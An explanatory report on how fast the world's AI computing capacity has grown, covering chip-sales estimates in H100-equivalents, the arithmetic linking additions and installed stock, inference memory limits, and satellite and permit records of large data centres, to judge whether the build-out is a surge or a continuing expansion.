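# The growth of AI compute, and whether the data-centre build-out is a one-time surge or a continuing expansion

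## What is being counted, and what the question means

AI compute is the computing power of the specialised chips that train and run artificial-intelligence models. Its growth sped up sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates chip sales and data-centre capacity from company accounts, satellite images and permits. According to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, the leading chip of 2023 and 2024, by the end of 2025. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1% of world economic output.

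People disagree about whether data-centre building will continue on this scale. Some see a one-time surge, in which companies put up a first wave of sites and building then levels off or falls. Others expect a continuing expansion, in which new chips, money and power keep making each year's building larger than the last. The dispute is harder to settle because dollars spent, chips added and chips in place can move in different directions in the same year.

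An AI chip is a processor that performs a huge number of simple arithmetic operations at once. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) lead the market, and Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are the best-known alternatives. A top Nvidia chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. A data centre is the group of buildings that houses the chips and their power supply and cooling. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes Nvidia's standard rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to large chillers or cooling towers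 outside.

The two main uses of AI chips are training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers over a huge body of data. Inference runs the finished model for its users, every time it answers a question or takes a step in a task. Most AI chips can do either, so the end of a training run does not by itself leave a site idle.

### Why forecasts of AI start from compute

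Compute is one of the main inputs to better models, and some forecasters have tried to say exactly how much depends on it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked with the "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR measures: the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, while the compute that went into research and training also grew at a steady rate. In their model the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by an algorithmic factor, and the growth of that factor depends in turn on the growth of compute for experiments. Both parts therefore inherit the growth of compute, which gives

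growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of research and training compute,

where *c* is a constant. Halve the growth rate of compute and the growth rate of the horizon halves too. When the three fed in OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028, a time horizon of one month arrived in 2033 instead of 2029.

The result depends on their explicit assumption that compute, rather than the labour of human or AI researchers, limits algorithmic progress. If AI systems can speed up research without more chips, the proportionality fails. The other half of the model, that the horizon rises as a fixed power of training compute, held reasonably well when they tested it on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, but two families are a small sample, and the relation flattened somewhat at the top.

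The forecast in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes a possibility that Whitfill and colleagues exclude. It assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, but that the pace of progress grows with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. More capable models also make research more productive. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Three months of extra chips cannot explain that acceleration, so most of it must come from the models' contribution to research. A slowdown in building would presumably matter less in those late stages than Whitfill and colleagues' equation implies. Even so, both forecasts depend on the growth rate of compute, and an error in that rate would change the dates they predict.

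### The units

A FLOP, short for "floating-point operation", is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOPs measure an amount of work, while FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures speed. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 model took around 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A 2024 iPad Pro, at 38 trillion operations a second, would need some 400,000 years to do the same work. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at full rated speed would need about a month, and longer in practice because chips rarely reach that speed.

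A chip's speed also depends on the precision of the numbers. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles the rate at which the chip handles them, so a fair comparison has to fix one precision. Epoch AI uses 8-bit numbers and takes the H100 as its yardstick:

H100-equivalents = (number of chips × 8-bit FLOP/s per chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵).

The H100-equivalent, or H100e, is a convenient unit, but it measures only a chip's rated arithmetic speed. Serving a model to users also depends on how fast data moves through memory and between chips. In a November 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Jason Li estimated that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks step by step) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. H100e therefore understated the growth in capacity for that kind of work.

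Builders and utilities usually describe a data centre's size in gigawatts (GW), meaning the power it can draw. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the average electricity use of Seattle. The figure can refer to IT power, which covers the servers and network equipment, or to total facility power, which also includes cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI estimates that these add 20–50%. Actual consumption averages only 60–80% of capacity. The chips account for less than half of total facility power. Epoch AI estimates that a site full of Nvidia's GB200 systems, at peak operation, draws 2.44 watts for every watt the chips draw.

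The amount of compute a gigawatt can run depends on the generation of chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 needs 1,453 watts of IT power, including its share of the server and network, so one gigawatt runs about 0.69 million H100e. A chip in a GB200 system, from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, needs 2,090 watts. Only about 480,000 of these fit in a gigawatt, but each counts as 2.53 H100e, which makes 1.21 million H100e, or 1.76 times as much compute for the same power. For Rubin, the generation after that, Nvidia advertises 40,000 chips in a 100-megawatt site with a combined 8-bit speed of 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which scales up to about 3.5 million H100e per gigawatt. That figure rests on Nvidia's own site design and is not strictly comparable with Epoch AI's two, but compute per gigawatt is clearly rising. The records for the largest single site show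 the same trend, having doubled every ten months in power but every seven in compute since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### Spending, additions, stock and share

Spending, or capital expenditure (capex), is the money that companies spend on chips, buildings and power equipment in a given period. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. A large site takes around two years to build, so companies spend some of the money long before any chip is running.

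Additions are the AI compute that companies sell or switch on in a quarter or a year. They depend on spending but are not proportional to it, because price-performance (the computing power that one dollar of chips buys) has roughly doubled every two and a half years since the early 2010s, according to Epoch AI. The installed stock is all the AI compute in existence at a given date, excluding what owners have retired.

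The compute that one developer can use is a narrower quantity still. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about five million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total. But Google rents a good part of this to outside customers and uses some of the rest for things like recommendation systems, so its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, may have been able to use slightly under half. OpenAI, by contrast, rents nearly all the compute it uses. A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's for several years if its share keeps rising, but that growth has to slow when there is little left to take.

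Additions and stock are tied together by simple bookkeeping:

stock next year = stock now + additions − retirements.

Suppose the stock is 100, additions hold at 60 a year and owners retire 5 a year. The stock then grows to 155, 210 and 265 over the next three years, while its yearly growth factor falls from 1.55 to 1.35 to 1.26. A chart would therefore be flat, rising or falling depending on whether it showed additions, the stock or the growth factor.

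Retirements have little effect on the total stock of compute while additions are growing fast. Epoch AI puts the typical life of a chip at three to six years. If additions grow 2.5-fold a year and chips last five years, the chips retiring today were added when annual additions were about a hundredth of their present size (2.5⁵ is roughly 98). If additions levelled off, retirements would equal them after one chip lifetime, and the stock would stop growing.

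Chips are sold some time before they are used. Most sales estimates are based on revenue that Nvidia and other vendors record after delivering the hardware, often to a firm that assembles servers, which must then be installed in a data centre. Epoch AI assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters, most likely about one, but acknowledges that detailed evidence is lacking. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, disclosed an installation time of about three months in 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of that year. Early in 2025, overheating racks delayed many buyers of GB200 systems by months.

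With the stock tripling in a year, even a short lag between sale and operation makes a large difference to how much compute is running. Of the 20 million H100e that vendors had sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in operation if the lag was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. The lag also means that a shortage of power or finished buildings shows up late in sales, because customers first store the chips they cannot plug in and only later buy fewer.

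### Growth factors and tenfold times

A yearly growth factor *g* is the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year. Growth of 70% is a factor of 1.7, and growth of 150% is a factor of 2.5. After *t* years at a constant factor, the quantity is *g*ᵗ times its starting value. Its doubling time is therefore 1 / log₂(*g*) years, and it grows tenfold in 1 / log₁₀(*g*) years.

| Yearly growth factor *g* | Doubling time | Time to a tenfold gain |
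|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 3.3 years |
| 2.5 | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 3.3 | 7 months | 1.9 years |
| 4 | 6 months | 1.7 years |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 1 year |

A fall from fourfold to twofold annual growth doubles the time needed for each tenfold gain, from 20 months to 40. This is also what Whitfill and colleagues mean by halving a growth rate.

Two of the rows are estimates of how fast the world's AI compute has grown. The factor of 2.5 is Epoch AI's October 2026 figure for the growth of quarterly additions since 2024, and 3.3 is its earlier figure for the growth of total capacity since 2022. These are consistent, because they measure different things and the second also covers 2023, when additions grew about sixfold. If additions kept growing by a constant factor, the growth of total capacity would settle at the same factor, because recent purchases would make up most of the total.

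### What "surge" and "expansion" claim

A one-time surge means that yearly additions of compute rise to a peak and then stay flat or fall. A continuing expansion means that additions keep growing from year to year, even if that growth slows. Both terms refer to additions rather than to the total stock, which would keep growing for some years after a surge had peaked. Growth has slowed markedly, from sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold since, but additions are still growing.

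The answer can depend on the unit. Suppose spending levels off. Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has been almost flat over time, so level spending would buy about the same number of gigawatts every year. But each new gigawatt holds more H100e than the last, so at the historical rate of improvement, the compute added each year would still grow by about a third annually. The build-out would look like a surge that had levelled off if measured in dollars or gigawatts, but like a slow expansion if measured in H100e.

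The clearest evidence for a surge would be a year or more in which additions, in H100e, failed to grow although a new generation of chips was on sale. One or two flat quarters would not be enough. Epoch AI already sees some signs of slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin by the end of July 2026. Other evidence for a surge would include:

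- builders finishing sites without breaking ground on new ones;
- large buyers cutting their spending plans;
- chips piling up in storage;
- rental prices falling faster than the arrival of better chips would explain.

It would be evidence of continuing expansion if additions to compute kept setting records once Rubin is shipping in volume, more capacity entered construction than left it, and rental prices held up as the stock grew. Rapid growth at a single developer would be weak evidence, since it may come from a larger share of the same total. High rental prices alone are ambiguous. They mean that customers want more compute than they can get, which encourages building, but prices would also be high if a shortage of memory or power had already stopped additions from growing.

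## Chip sales: how fast total capacity has grown

Most chip companies do not publish how many AI chips they sell, but they publish their revenue, and dividing revenue by price gives an estimate of volume. Epoch AI has used this approach, with variations, to estimate the sales of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon. Both growth factors in the table above, 3.3 and 2.5 a year, come from its dataset, which starts in 2022.

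### From revenue to computing power

For every quarter, the calculation adds up the same expression over all types of chip:

H100e sold = (revenue from the chip ÷ its average price) × H100e per chip.

Nvidia is the largest seller and the best documented. Each quarter it reports its data-centre division's revenue, separating "compute" (chips and servers) from the networking equipment that connects them. Compute revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after. Epoch AI subtracts 1–5% for software and cloud services and divides the rest among chip types, mostly using what Nvidia's managers tell investors. In the quarter to January 2025, for instance, Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell sales, about a third of the division's revenue.

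Prices are harder to estimate because Nvidia doesn't publish them for its flagship chips. Epoch AI uses press reports, analysts' estimates and manufacturing costs to estimate a price range for each chip. For 2025, the range is $22,000 to $30,000 for an H100 or H200, and $33,000 to $42,000 for a chip in a GB200 system. The ranges are wide partly because some customers buy bare chips while others buy whole servers from Nvidia, whose compute revenue includes the extra parts.

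The computing capacity that a given amount of revenue represents depends heavily on the split between chip types. The table converts one billion dollars of revenue into chips, using the midpoints of Epoch AI's 2025 price ranges. The H20 is a much weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules.

| Chip | Price | Chips per $1 billion | H100e per chip | H100e per $1 billion |
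|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $11,400 | 88,000 | 0.15 | 13,000 |
| H100 or H200 | $25,600 | 39,000 | 1 | 39,000 |
| Chip in a GB200 system | $37,200 | 27,000 | 2.53 | 68,000 |

Google designs its TPUs for its own data centres, so for most of this period it had no chip revenue to report. Epoch AI therefore uses the accounts of Broadcom, which turns Google's design into a finished product and orders it from the manufacturer TSMC. Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 fiscal year, 65–70% of it from custom processors. Meta, the other large customer, had spent about $1 billion, which was made public because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. That leaves $7–7.5 billion from Google.

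To get a price per TPU, Epoch AI adds up the cost of the processor, its memory, the packaging that joins them and the surrounding hardware, and then allows for Broadcom's profit margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin).

At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $12,500. Epoch AI's central estimate for the price of the seventh-generation TPU is $12,000, but one research firm put it at $8,000, and at that price the same revenue would imply 50% more chips. To account for such uncertainty, Epoch AI draws each uncertain input at random from its range, repeats the calculation many times, and reports the median and the range containing 90% of the results.

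Epoch AI relies on outside analysts for Huawei's output. Estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 chips, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 800,000. Epoch AI uses the higher figure, which it converts to 530,000 H100e. It leaves out chips from Meta, Microsoft, Intel and a number of start-ups, which it believes make up less than 10% of the world total.

### How the estimates compare with company disclosures

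Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped four million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and three million Blackwells outside China by October. His slide showed six million Blackwells because he counts the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. With each Blackwell at about 2.5 H100e, Huang's numbers come to 11.6 million H100e and Epoch AI's to 10.7 million, about 7% less. Epoch AI's estimate is close for a method built on reported prices, but the comparison is not a fully independent test, because Epoch AI had adjusted its Hopper prices partly to fit what Huang disclosed.

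Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon was too high. In January 2026 it estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based on the size of two large sites and a guess at their share of the total. A month later Amazon put the number at 1.4 million, and Epoch AI adopted that figure. A Trainium2 counts as about two thirds of an H100e, so the error was roughly 0.7 million H100e, which is 4% of the world total but a much larger share of Amazon's own capacity.

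Dividing revenue by an estimated price gives the wrong growth rate for chip sales if the estimate misses a change in prices, but an error of the same percentage in every quarter has no effect on growth. Cambricon discloses both revenue and units sold, and from these Epoch AI calculates that the average price of its main AI chip rose 26% in yuan between 2024 and 2025. Assuming a fixed price would have overstated the number of chips sold in 2025 by 26%. The same error could occur on a much larger scale if a shortage let Nvidia raise its prices faster than analysts noticed. In a slump, unnoticed discounts would make the fall in volume look larger than it was.

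### Two growth rates, mostly explained by 2023

When Epoch AI launched the dataset in January 2026, the total was more than 15 million H100e. Those chips would need over 10 gigawatts of power, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* equated to twice the consumption of New York City. The estimate for the end of 2025 is now about 20 million, and vendors sold at least half of that in 2025.

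Epoch AI earlier estimated growth at 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Juniewicz and You reported growth of 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This is below that interval, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap.

One might suppose that the gap arises because the earlier figure describes the stock and the later one additions. The wording of the two results suggests as much, but Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, explains that the 3.3 comes from a trend fitted to the amounts sold each quarter. Both figures therefore describe additions, and what separates them is the period. If additions grew sixfold in 2023 and 2.5-fold in each of the next two years, they grew 37.5-fold in all, and

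(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) ≈ 3.3 a year.

The earlier trend averaged one exceptional year with two that were more ordinary. Growth had already dropped in 2024, rather than suddenly between the two publications.

In the dataset's quarterly figures, sales rose exceptionally fast in 2023, from about 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later, a 5.9-fold increase. The number of Nvidia chips rose only 2.7-fold. The rest of Nvidia's increase came from the switch from the A100 to the H100, since an H100 counts for about three times as much as an A100. On a logarithmic scale, nearly half of the jump came from better chips, and the rest came from customers buying more chips after ChatGPT appeared.

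The series also has a small flaw. It includes AMD, Huawei and Amazon only from the first quarter of 2024, when they contribute about 232,000 H100e, or 25% of the total. Their addition makes sales appear to rise 73% over the previous quarter, although the other companies' sales rose only 30%. A trend line that includes earlier quarters is therefore somewhat too steep unless the analyst corrects for this change, which is another reason to prefer the figure that starts in 2024.

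The difference between stock and additions matters in the years after a surge. The sketch below sets additions in 2022 to 1 and assumes the stock had been growing 2.3-fold a year, the average since 2019 that Epoch AI found in an earlier study of Nvidia's chips. It treats each year's growth as a single step and ignores chip retirements.

| Year | Growth of additions | Additions | Stock at year's end | Growth of stock |
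|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | 1 | 1.8 | 2.30 |
| 2023 | 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 4.39 |
| 2024 | 2.5 | 15 | 22.8 | 2.93 |
| 2025 | 2.5 | 37.5 | 60.3 | 2.65 |
| 2026 | 2.5 | 93.8 | 154 | 2.56 |

The total stock of chip capacity grew more slowly than annual additions in 2023, because it still included chips from earlier years, but faster from 2024, because each year's purchases were large compared with the existing stock. Over the three years to the end of 2025, the stock grew by an average factor of 3.2 a year and additions by 3.3, so the long-run average is almost the same by either measure.

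The general rule, for a stock that grew by a factor *G* this year and additions that grow by a factor *g* next year, is

growth of the stock next year = 1 + *g* × (1 − 1/*G*).

Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 while newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold. Both figures are a little higher than in the sketch, partly because sales rose quarter by quarter through 2023 instead of jumping once. Putting *G* = 3 and *g* = 2.5 into the rule gives a stock that grows 2.67-fold in 2026, 2.56-fold in 2027 and 2.52-fold in 2028. A chart of total capacity would therefore show growth slowing for three more years even if additions kept growing 2.5-fold a year, so the slowdown alone would not mean that the build-out was ending.

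### Whether growth is still slowing

Additions may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is weak. Juniewicz and You had only about ten quarters of data, and ordinary variation around steady growth could easily have produced the apparent slowdown. Their other explanation is a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had begun to ship by late October 2026.

Past sales give this explanation some support. In the second and third quarters of 2022, when the A100 was near the end of its run, sales were almost flat at 71,000 and 74,000 H100e. Extrapolating from those quarters would have missed the sixfold growth of the year that followed. But ChatGPT arrived in the same months as the H100, so that growth cannot be attributed to the new chip alone. The next change of generation also brought no comparable pause. Hopper sales fell from 791,000 to 681,000 in the last quarter of 2024, but the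 first 201,000 Blackwells added about half a million H100e. A lull before Rubin is therefore plausible, but lulls don't precede every new generation. If Rubin sells in volume and additions still stay below the 2.5-fold trend, the explanation will be wrong.

Sales of Google's chips were meanwhile growing much faster than the trend. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, around 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI. The average TPU was also about a fifth more powerful, so their combined computing power doubled to two million H100e, more than all the vendors in the dataset sold in total in the third quarter of 2024. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, described to analysts high-volume deliveries of the seventh-generation TPU to both Google and Anthropic, and the first production shipments of an eighth-generation model, according to Constellation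 Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

Broadcom's revenue is consistent with this. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* puts the company's AI chip revenue for the quarter at $16.7 billion, up 221% from a year earlier. If custom processors still made up 65–70% of that, they brought in about $11 billion. At $12,000 each, 800,000 TPUs would account for $9.6 billion, which leaves a plausible amount for Broadcom's other customers. The company expected $21.7 billion in the following quarter, a 30% rise.

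If the world's stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, vendors sold about 13 million that year, or a little over three million a quarter. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would bring sales to roughly eight million a quarter by the middle of 2026. The extra million from TPUs would then raise the world's quarterly additions by about 12%, around half of the 25% quarterly rise needed for steady growth at that rate. But Google's quarterly figures are jumpy because its production tends to switch quickly from one model to the next, without the long overlap typical of Nvidia. The doubling in TPUs is therefore weak evidence of how fast total additions were growing, though it is good evidence that they had not stopped growing by mid-2026.

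### Where the chips have gone

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including chips that China makes itself) and less than a fifth everywhere else, according to customs records and production data that Epoch AI published in October 2026. Worldwide growth therefore mainly reflects growth in the United States, and shortages of power, building permits or finance there would affect it far more than equal shortages elsewhere.

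China's share looks smaller when measured by computing power than by number of chips. Nvidia sold nearly a million H20s in 2024, but at 0.15 H100e each they amounted to only about 144,000 H100e. Huawei's 2025 output comes to about 4% of that year's world total, and Cambricon's 110,000 main AI chips add less than 30,000 H100e. Customs records show only where the hardware arrived, and a company in one country can rent chips in another, so the geographic split is a poor guide to who uses them.

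### Whether 8-bit operations are the right unit

Two chips with the same H100e rating can differ in ways that customers pay for. Epoch AI's sales estimates list the H100 and H200 together, at one H100e each, although the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. Epoch AI estimates that the extra memory alone could have raised the H200's price by about $4,000.

Memory matters because of the way a model writes. It produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch the model's internal numbers from memory. Its speed then depends on whichever step is slower:

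operations per second = the smaller of (rated FLOP/s) and (bytes fetched per second × operations per byte).

When a chip generates text using 8-bit numbers, it uses each byte it fetches for two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every user in the batch it is handling. A batch of 32 users therefore gives about 64 operations per byte. An H100 can fetch about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, which limits it to at most 2.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 11% of its rated speed. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a chip specialised for this work, also describes an H100 running far below its arithmetic limit when it generates text in small batches. Training uses more of the chip's arithmetic capacity because the chip applies each number it fetches to far more data.

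Agents add to the strain because their later requests include a growing record of earlier steps, as SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, notes in *Agentic inference*. The chips store intermediate results for the whole record to avoid processing it again at every step. Long sessions fill the fast memory beside the processor, as SemiAnalysis explains in an account of how it tests such workloads, and the operator has to move some of these results to slower memory or other machines. Memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips can then matter as much as arithmetic speed.

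Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, introduced in November 2026, rates chips on memory and communication between chips as well as on FLOP/s, because a new chip can improve on an old one at inference by much more than its arithmetic speed suggests (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with the sales data to estimate that capacity for agentic work grew 4.6×, compared with 2.6× for 8-bit compute. If both figures describe the whole stock, as the word "capacity" implies, the growth in 8-bit compute is close to the 2.67× that the bookkeeping rule predicts for 2026, and the average H100e in the stock could handle about 1.8 times (4.6 / 2.6) as much agentic work as a year earlier.

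This makes a flat year in H100e weaker evidence that the expansion has ended, since the amount of work the chips could do might still be rising quickly. But 4.6 should not simply replace 2.5 as the growth rate of AI compute, because it covers only one year and one kind of work. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that the balance agents need between arithmetic, memory speed and memory size varies substantially with the task and the design of the model, so an index built for one balance will misjudge others. Some of the gain may also be hard to repeat. Racks that link 72 chips became the usual form of Blackwell during 2025, and the stock of chips can shift from small servers to such racks only once.

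### Storage, retirement and idle time

The dataset counts a chip as capacity once its designer sells or ships it, even if the chip is still in storage. Nvidia's financial quarters end about a month after the calendar quarters and Broadcom's about two months before them, so Epoch AI uses interpolation to spread each company's sales across calendar quarters. This would make a sudden peak in sales look more gradual, and the peak would appear in the data only after the companies had published their results.

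Epoch AI does not model retirements, so its total includes chips that owners have switched off. The error is small for now, because all the 2022 sales in the dataset add up to about 280,000 H100e, or 1.4% of the stock at the end of 2025. It will grow when owners retire the large numbers of chips they bought in 2024 and 2025.

Sales figures also don't measure how heavily the chips are used. A company that buys 100,000 H100s adds 100,000 H100e to the world total whether it runs them around the clock or leaves half of them idle for lack of customers.

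## Satellite images, permits and construction records: what is being built

Construction records cover the buildings rather than the chips. They show where there is enough power and cooling to run chips, and which sites companies have started but not finished. Most of the argument about 2027 depends on these records.

### From cooling equipment to computing power

A large AI site has to release its heat outdoors, which makes it hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts search satellite images for rows of cooling units with fans on top, and for the backup generators and substation that distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. They count and measure the cooling units, and use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Then

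IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Multiplying the result by 1.2 for a hyperscaler, or by 1.4 for other operators, gives total facility power.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which their model converts to 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, equivalent to about 212 MW. The method produced a large error at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where the analysts mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 GW, about four times their current estimate of 369 MW for the first building. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80%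 of the time.

Permits and company statements provide a check. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so builders normally need an air-quality permit that lists the number and size of the generators. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI settled on 147 MW of total facility power per building, based on six sources with figures between 139 and 190 MW.

Getting from power to computing power requires knowing which chips are inside:

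number of chips = IT power ÷ IT power per chip.

Owners rarely disclose which chips a data centre uses. Epoch AI usually infers this from its own estimates of which chips each company has bought, assuming they go into service a quarter after their sale. A site's estimated compute is therefore not fully independent of the sales data, and an error about which company bought which chips would affect both. The estimate of the site's power is more independent of the sales data.

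The evidence is unusually good for Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) site in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reconstructs its growth. In September 2025, images showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW, and gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi that were not yet fully connected. By October the turbines looked connected. The company's stock-market filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors drawing 210 MW. Adding 14% for other computing equipment gives 239 MW of IT power, and at 2.53 H100e per chip the cluster comes to 278,000 H100e. The filing lists another 330,000 chips in two later stages, and images of cooling and turbines suggest that all of them had power by mid-June 2026, bringing the total to 1.11 million H100e.

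### How much of the world this covers

When Epoch AI launched the dataset in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. Coverage was 26% at the end of March 2026, and Epoch AI put it at 44%, across 86 sites, in September. By early December the dataset listed 99 sites, which had 15.7 GW of IT power by Epoch AI's count. They held an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

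The dataset's coverage tripled in about a year, so its total would have grown fast even if nobody had built anything. The dataset is therefore a poor guide to the growth of world compute, but a good one to the history of individual sites, particularly the largest, which the analysts look for first. Most of the missing sites are under 100 MW or outside the United States. Amazon's standard buildings are also hard to measure from above, because they can house tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling equipment outside.

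### The record for a single site

The largest AI data centre in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100e. By late May 2026, the largest had 760,000, a 9.5-fold increase in 21 months. The table gives the main steps from Epoch AI's timeline.

| Date | Largest site | Owner | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion | Google | 80,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
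| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |

The first and last rows imply growth of 3.5-fold a year. A trend line through all the records gives 3.3-fold, or a doubling every seven months. But the line is fitted to only ten observations, each with an uncertain size and date. Epoch AI randomly altered the data within plausible errors and refitted the line 1,000 times. The middle 90% of the results ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

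Later revisions suggest that errors of this size are realistic. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's list of the five largest sites by compute omitted Prometheus, which had supposedly reached 760,000 H100e in May, although the fifth site had only 637,000. Within days Prometheus was back on the list, at 770,000.

The record for power has doubled every ten months, so it has grown only 2.3-fold a year. The remaining factor of about 1.4 a year (3.3 / 2.3) comes from chips that do more computing per watt.

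An older baseline comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which covers some 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and fits trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they started up. Their performance grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 2.7. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year (1.6 × 1.6 ≈ 2.5). Power needs doubled every year, and hardware costs grew almost as fast. The dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity, but the trend draws on many more systems and a longer period than the trend for the single largest site.

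Growth in the record may have sped up after 2024, from 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold a year, but the evidence is weak because 2.5 lies within the later estimate's range of 2.3 to 5.1. The two studies also measure different things, since Pilz and colleagues used 16-bit operations and the ten leading systems instead of one.

### Whether the record has paused

In June 2026, Epoch AI extended its timeline to sites still under construction. It expected Colossus 2 to become the largest site that summer, with 1.1 million H100e, and no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. Two very large sites, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, would then open and bring the size of the largest site back to its trend. The next table compares the June timeline with the dataset as of the end of November.

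| Site | June 2026 timeline | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million in July 2026 | 1.1 million in June, 1.48 million by end of November |
| Abilene | 1.0 million in November 2026 | 1.02 million in November |
| New Carlisle | 820,000 in June 2026 | 818,000 in October |
| Prometheus | 1.0 million in October 2026 | 770,000 at end of November |
| Cedar Rapids | 990,000 in November 2026, 3.5 million a year later | 510,000 due in December 2026, 2.25 million in November 2027 |
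| Hyperion | 3.7 million in January 2028 | 2.8 million due at end of 2028, 5.2 million a year later |

The June timeline correctly showed no other site overtaking Colossus 2 by the end of November, but it did not include further growth at Colossus 2 itself. The site added a third to its compute in the autumn, so the record did not pause. Its 1.48 million H100e almost exactly matches the 1.46 million that the trend line gives for the end of November.

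The expected return to trend in late 2027 now looks less likely. The trend line reaches about 4.6 million H100e in mid-November 2027, roughly twice the current projection for Cedar Rapids. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that this projection fell from 3.67 million to 2.25 million in a single day. The analysts had decided that the chips probably belonged to Meta and that more of them would be an older type. The site's planned power did not change, and the October images in Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* show three buildings that look complete from outside, with many vehicles parked beside them. The revision was therefore to the estimate of what the buildings would contain.

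Hyperion, by contrast, is delayed by its electricity supply rather than by construction. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* reports that the first three buildings were complete in September 2026 and their cooling nearly complete, but it puts the start of operations at the end of 2028, when two gas-fired power plants are due.

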